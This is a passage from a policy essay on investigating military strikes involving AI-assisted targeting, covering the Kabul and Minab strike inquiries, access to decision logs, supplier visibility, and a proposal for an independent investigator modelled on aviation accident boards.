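Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. He had the same data the strike team had, as well as its communications, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), and his team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). His team saw in the video that a child was in the compound two minutes before the launch. Nobody had noticed the child at the time,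 CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports.

Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said as saying he had "the luxury of time to review that data over weeks", while the team had hours. That comparison is fair to the people who fired, and the difference in time limits what an investigator can prove from a recording. If the truck drone's last frames showed children, an investigator could establish that they were visible, but not that a reasonable operator would have seen them.

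Said found execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes). He found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence, and described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. He left discipline to the chain of command, which recommended punishing nobody. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted that recommendation in December 2021.

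The full report stayed classified. The Intercept (2021) describes a one-page summary and notes that Said did not share the specific intelligence behind the strike. Ahmadi's employer, represented by lawyers from the ACLU, a civil liberties group, had to respond without being able to read the report. The New York Times later sued for and obtained the video and a redacted version of an earlier military investigation.

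Sixteen people faced possible discipline over Kunduz, while nobody was punished over Kabul. The quality of the records doesn't explain this difference. Both inquiries described an accumulation of mistakes, but they reached different legal findings. The Kunduz commander thought some people had broken the rules of engagement, whereas Said's Kabul inquiry found no breach of law. Records supply facts for that judgment, but officials must decide what counts as a breach.

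The two cases are useful evidence of what an armed force does once it knows what happened. They offer little evidence on whether investigators could understand an AI system's log, or whether commanders would accept a wrong label as an excuse. They are also unusual because a famous charity and determined reporters kept up the pressure, and a strike on a truck in a remote district might attract neither.

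### Minab, 2026

The closest case involving AI is the American missile strike on the school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while other reports give a figure of 175. The article relies on unnamed officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation.

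Their account describes several failures besides the outdated database entry. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Using the Maven software, staff did in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours.

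Some staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

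If the officials are right, an ordinary decision log could easily omit how AI contributed. The log might show that Maven displayed the entry and that a person approved it, but it would not show that the person thought Maven had already checked the entry's age. A field stating who or what had checked the age, and when, would expose that misunderstanding.

The Pentagon's investigation of the Iran school strike began in March, and by September officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November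 midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to delay releasing the report until after the elections. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still going on. By early December, nine months after the strike, there was no sign of a published report.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Its report is not binding, and such missions can't compel a government to open its targeting files.

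No armed force appears to have published a strike inquiry that examined AI's role in choosing the target. Whether records of AI-supported targeting lead to accountability therefore remains untested in public.

### Who can open the log

The truck drone's log would interest at least eight groups, whose access under American arrangements is roughly as follows.

| Who | What they can see | What can stop them |
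|---|---|---|
| The armed force | Everything it stored | Deletion, or records in separate systems |
| Inspectors | Usually the same, including classified files | The Secretary of Defense can halt some sensitive investigations, but must give Congress the reasons |
| Military prosecutors | Evidence relevant to a possible offence | Commanders may settle a case with reprimands; the supplier may hold the software needed for tests |
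| Legislators | Reports and closed briefings | They may lack the votes for a subpoena, and can't freely publish secrets |
| Courts | What the parties produce | The government can claim state secrecy, and the law bars most damages claims for harm abroad |
| Allies | What the owner agrees to share | Markings that exclude foreigners |
| The software supplier | Its own development records, and sometimes the system in use | Classification and the contract |
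| Victims | What somebody publishes or tells them | All of the above |

Classification can keep records from nearly everyone outside the armed force. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) originally carried a cover marking that barred foreign nationals from reading it, which would have excluded allied governments as well as the Afghan families. If an ally had supplied the intelligence about the truck, it might never learn that the intelligence was wrong.

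Legislators can override some of this secrecy. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would give the armed services committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. But that deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides whether the investigation is complete. The bill was still under negotiation on 2 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The opposition Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so their committee chairs will soon be able to issue subpoenas.

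American families face secrecy too. An Iranian drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, in an attack that had nothing to do with American AI. The Army has not published its report, which is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Officers briefed the families in person, but one relative said a briefing of roughly three hours told her nothing new. The truck victims' family lived in a district the military had just attacked, and had little reason to expect better treatment.

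Trade secrecy mainly hinders people who want to test the software. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing, with warnings, even though its developer would not disclose how the factors were weighted. A manufacturer could similarly refuse to let the family's lawyer examine the truck classifier. A court can allow an expert to examine the software in confidence, and a ministry can avoid this dispute by buying the right to such tests in the original contract.

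Deletion is worse than secrecy because nobody can reverse it. If the military had erased its Kunduz records after six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for many civilian logs, they would have been gone 26 days before the charity could read the report. A rule that preserves records once someone reports a death would help, but the unit may not know that it has killed civilians, so it is safer to keep the records of every strike for years. Lack of storage is a poor reason to delete them. An hour of compressed video for each of the 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign would take up about 29 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

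### What suppliers can see

The Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir employees with high-level security clearances keep Maven running at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. How much they can see of individual strikes is not public. After Minab, the company added features to its product to re-examine intelligence and flag possible errors, while Congress and the families were still waiting for an explanation.

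A company that supplies only a language model may see much less. In March 2026, during its legal dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic told a court that it could not see what military users typed into Claude on classified systems, and could not alter the model there or switch it off. If Claude had left a date out of a target summary, Anthropic would not have known unless the military told it.

OpenAI described a different arrangement when it announced its own agreement for classified networks in February. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would control the safety checks, and that staff with security clearances would be involved. This might let the company notice misuse or a repeated error. But OpenAI published only parts of the contract, so outsiders can't tell what those staff may record or whom they may inform.

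An audit clause can let the government inspect a supplier, or let a supplier inspect the government's use of its product. Standard American procurement clauses let government auditors examine a contractor's records, usually until three years after the final payment, mainly to check finances and compliance. The Pentagon's new software rules go further for some AI services, letting designated authorities monitor how people use them. Neither gives the supplier a right to inspect the government's use, or necessarily lets an outside investigator rerun the model that produced a particular recommendation.

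Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told reporters that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that users of such tools often develop understandings that differ from the contract. As well as allocating responsibility, a useful contract would therefore require the screen to show which checks the software had made. The supplier also has an interest in blaming the data or the user, which is a reason to let somebody else test the software after a reported death.

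### How civil aviation investigates accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, calls for an independent authority, rather than the airline, to investigate crashes. The authority's sole aim is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. The countries of the airline and the manufacturer can send representatives, and the authority should publish its final report within a year if possible.

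In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents. People suing for damages can't use the Board's report as evidence, but they can use other evidence of the same facts. The Board may publish a transcript of a cockpit voice recording but not the recording. These protections encourage pilots and engineers to speak openly. Police and courts can still pursue wrongdoing through their own inquiries.

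Even an independent investigator can't recover a record that nobody kept. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder overwrote the audio because it held only two hours. Boeing also couldn't find any record of someone removing the panel at the factory. The National Transportation Safety Board still established that four bolts were missing, but it lacked the evidence it most needed to trace who had left them out.

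Aviation keeps safety investigations separate from efforts to assign blame, but people can still be convicted, including for military attacks. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Dutch Safety Board identified the type of missile, while a separate criminal investigation pursued the people responsible. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence.

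The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, so after Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, it investigated an attack by its own armed forces. French specialists read the aircraft's recorders, which held nothing about why the missile crew fired. In its report, Iran blamed a misaligned radar and the missile crew's mistakes, and Canadian officials complained that the report did not explain the underlying causes. An Iranian military court later convicted ten people, but this was only part of accountability, because the families had also wanted a credible explanation.

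### An independent investigator for military AI

In the truck case, an equivalent body would need staff with security clearances and a head whom the military could not dismiss. It would be able to freeze the log, question the operator, rerun the classifier and publish its findings without the details that would help an enemy.

The best reason to create such a body is that it would look for faults across many incidents. A unit investigating one strike may conclude that the operator made a mistake, when logs from ten units might show that the same classifier reacts to canvas covers in all of them. A body with those logs could find the fault and warn every user. It could start with the repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft bill.

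Its independence would also make its findings easier to believe, but might not change them. Said, who reviewed the Kabul strike on Austin's orders, was outside the strike team's chain of command, yet he reached largely the same conclusions as the first inquiry. A duty to publish more than one page would probably have helped more in that case than independence did.

Armed forces already have ways to separate fact-finding from blame. After serious aircraft accidents, the US Air Force runs a confidential safety investigation and a separate one that produces a public report. The Army likewise limited its inquiry into the Kuwait attack to facts and circumstances, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. But the inquiry was still internal, and a wounded officer, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has called for an outside investigation.

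There are serious objections to investigating military strikes the way aviation accidents are investigated. An aviation investigator can usually reach the wreckage, whereas a strike site may be in enemy territory. Everyone involved in a flight wants it to land safely, but a strike is meant to destroy something, so an investigator can't treat every death as a malfunction. Whether the attackers took enough precautions is also partly a legal question. And in aviation, the country where an accident happens usually leads the investigation, so Iran would have led the one into Minab, which Washington would not have accepted.

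The number of strikes is another problem. If 1 per cent of those 13,000 strikes in Iran had needed a full inquiry, there would have been 130 inquiries. The Kunduz team had at least 15 members, and its report was dated 39 days after the strike. Investigating 130 strikes at once with teams of 15 would take 1,950 people. The body would have to choose the gravest cases and those that might reveal a common fault, and use the logs to find them.

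Victims could also object that the military could use an investigation by a body that doesn't assign blame to claim it had dealt with the matter. That risk is real, but the body's design can reduce it. Aviation investigations protect what people say because they might otherwise keep quiet. The drone's log doesn't need that protection, since the drone records the same data whoever may read it later. The operator's interview could stay confidential while the log also went to a military prosecutor, and the body could have a duty to report signs of a crime. The family would still depend on the prosecutor to act, but the military could no longer keep the only copy of the log.
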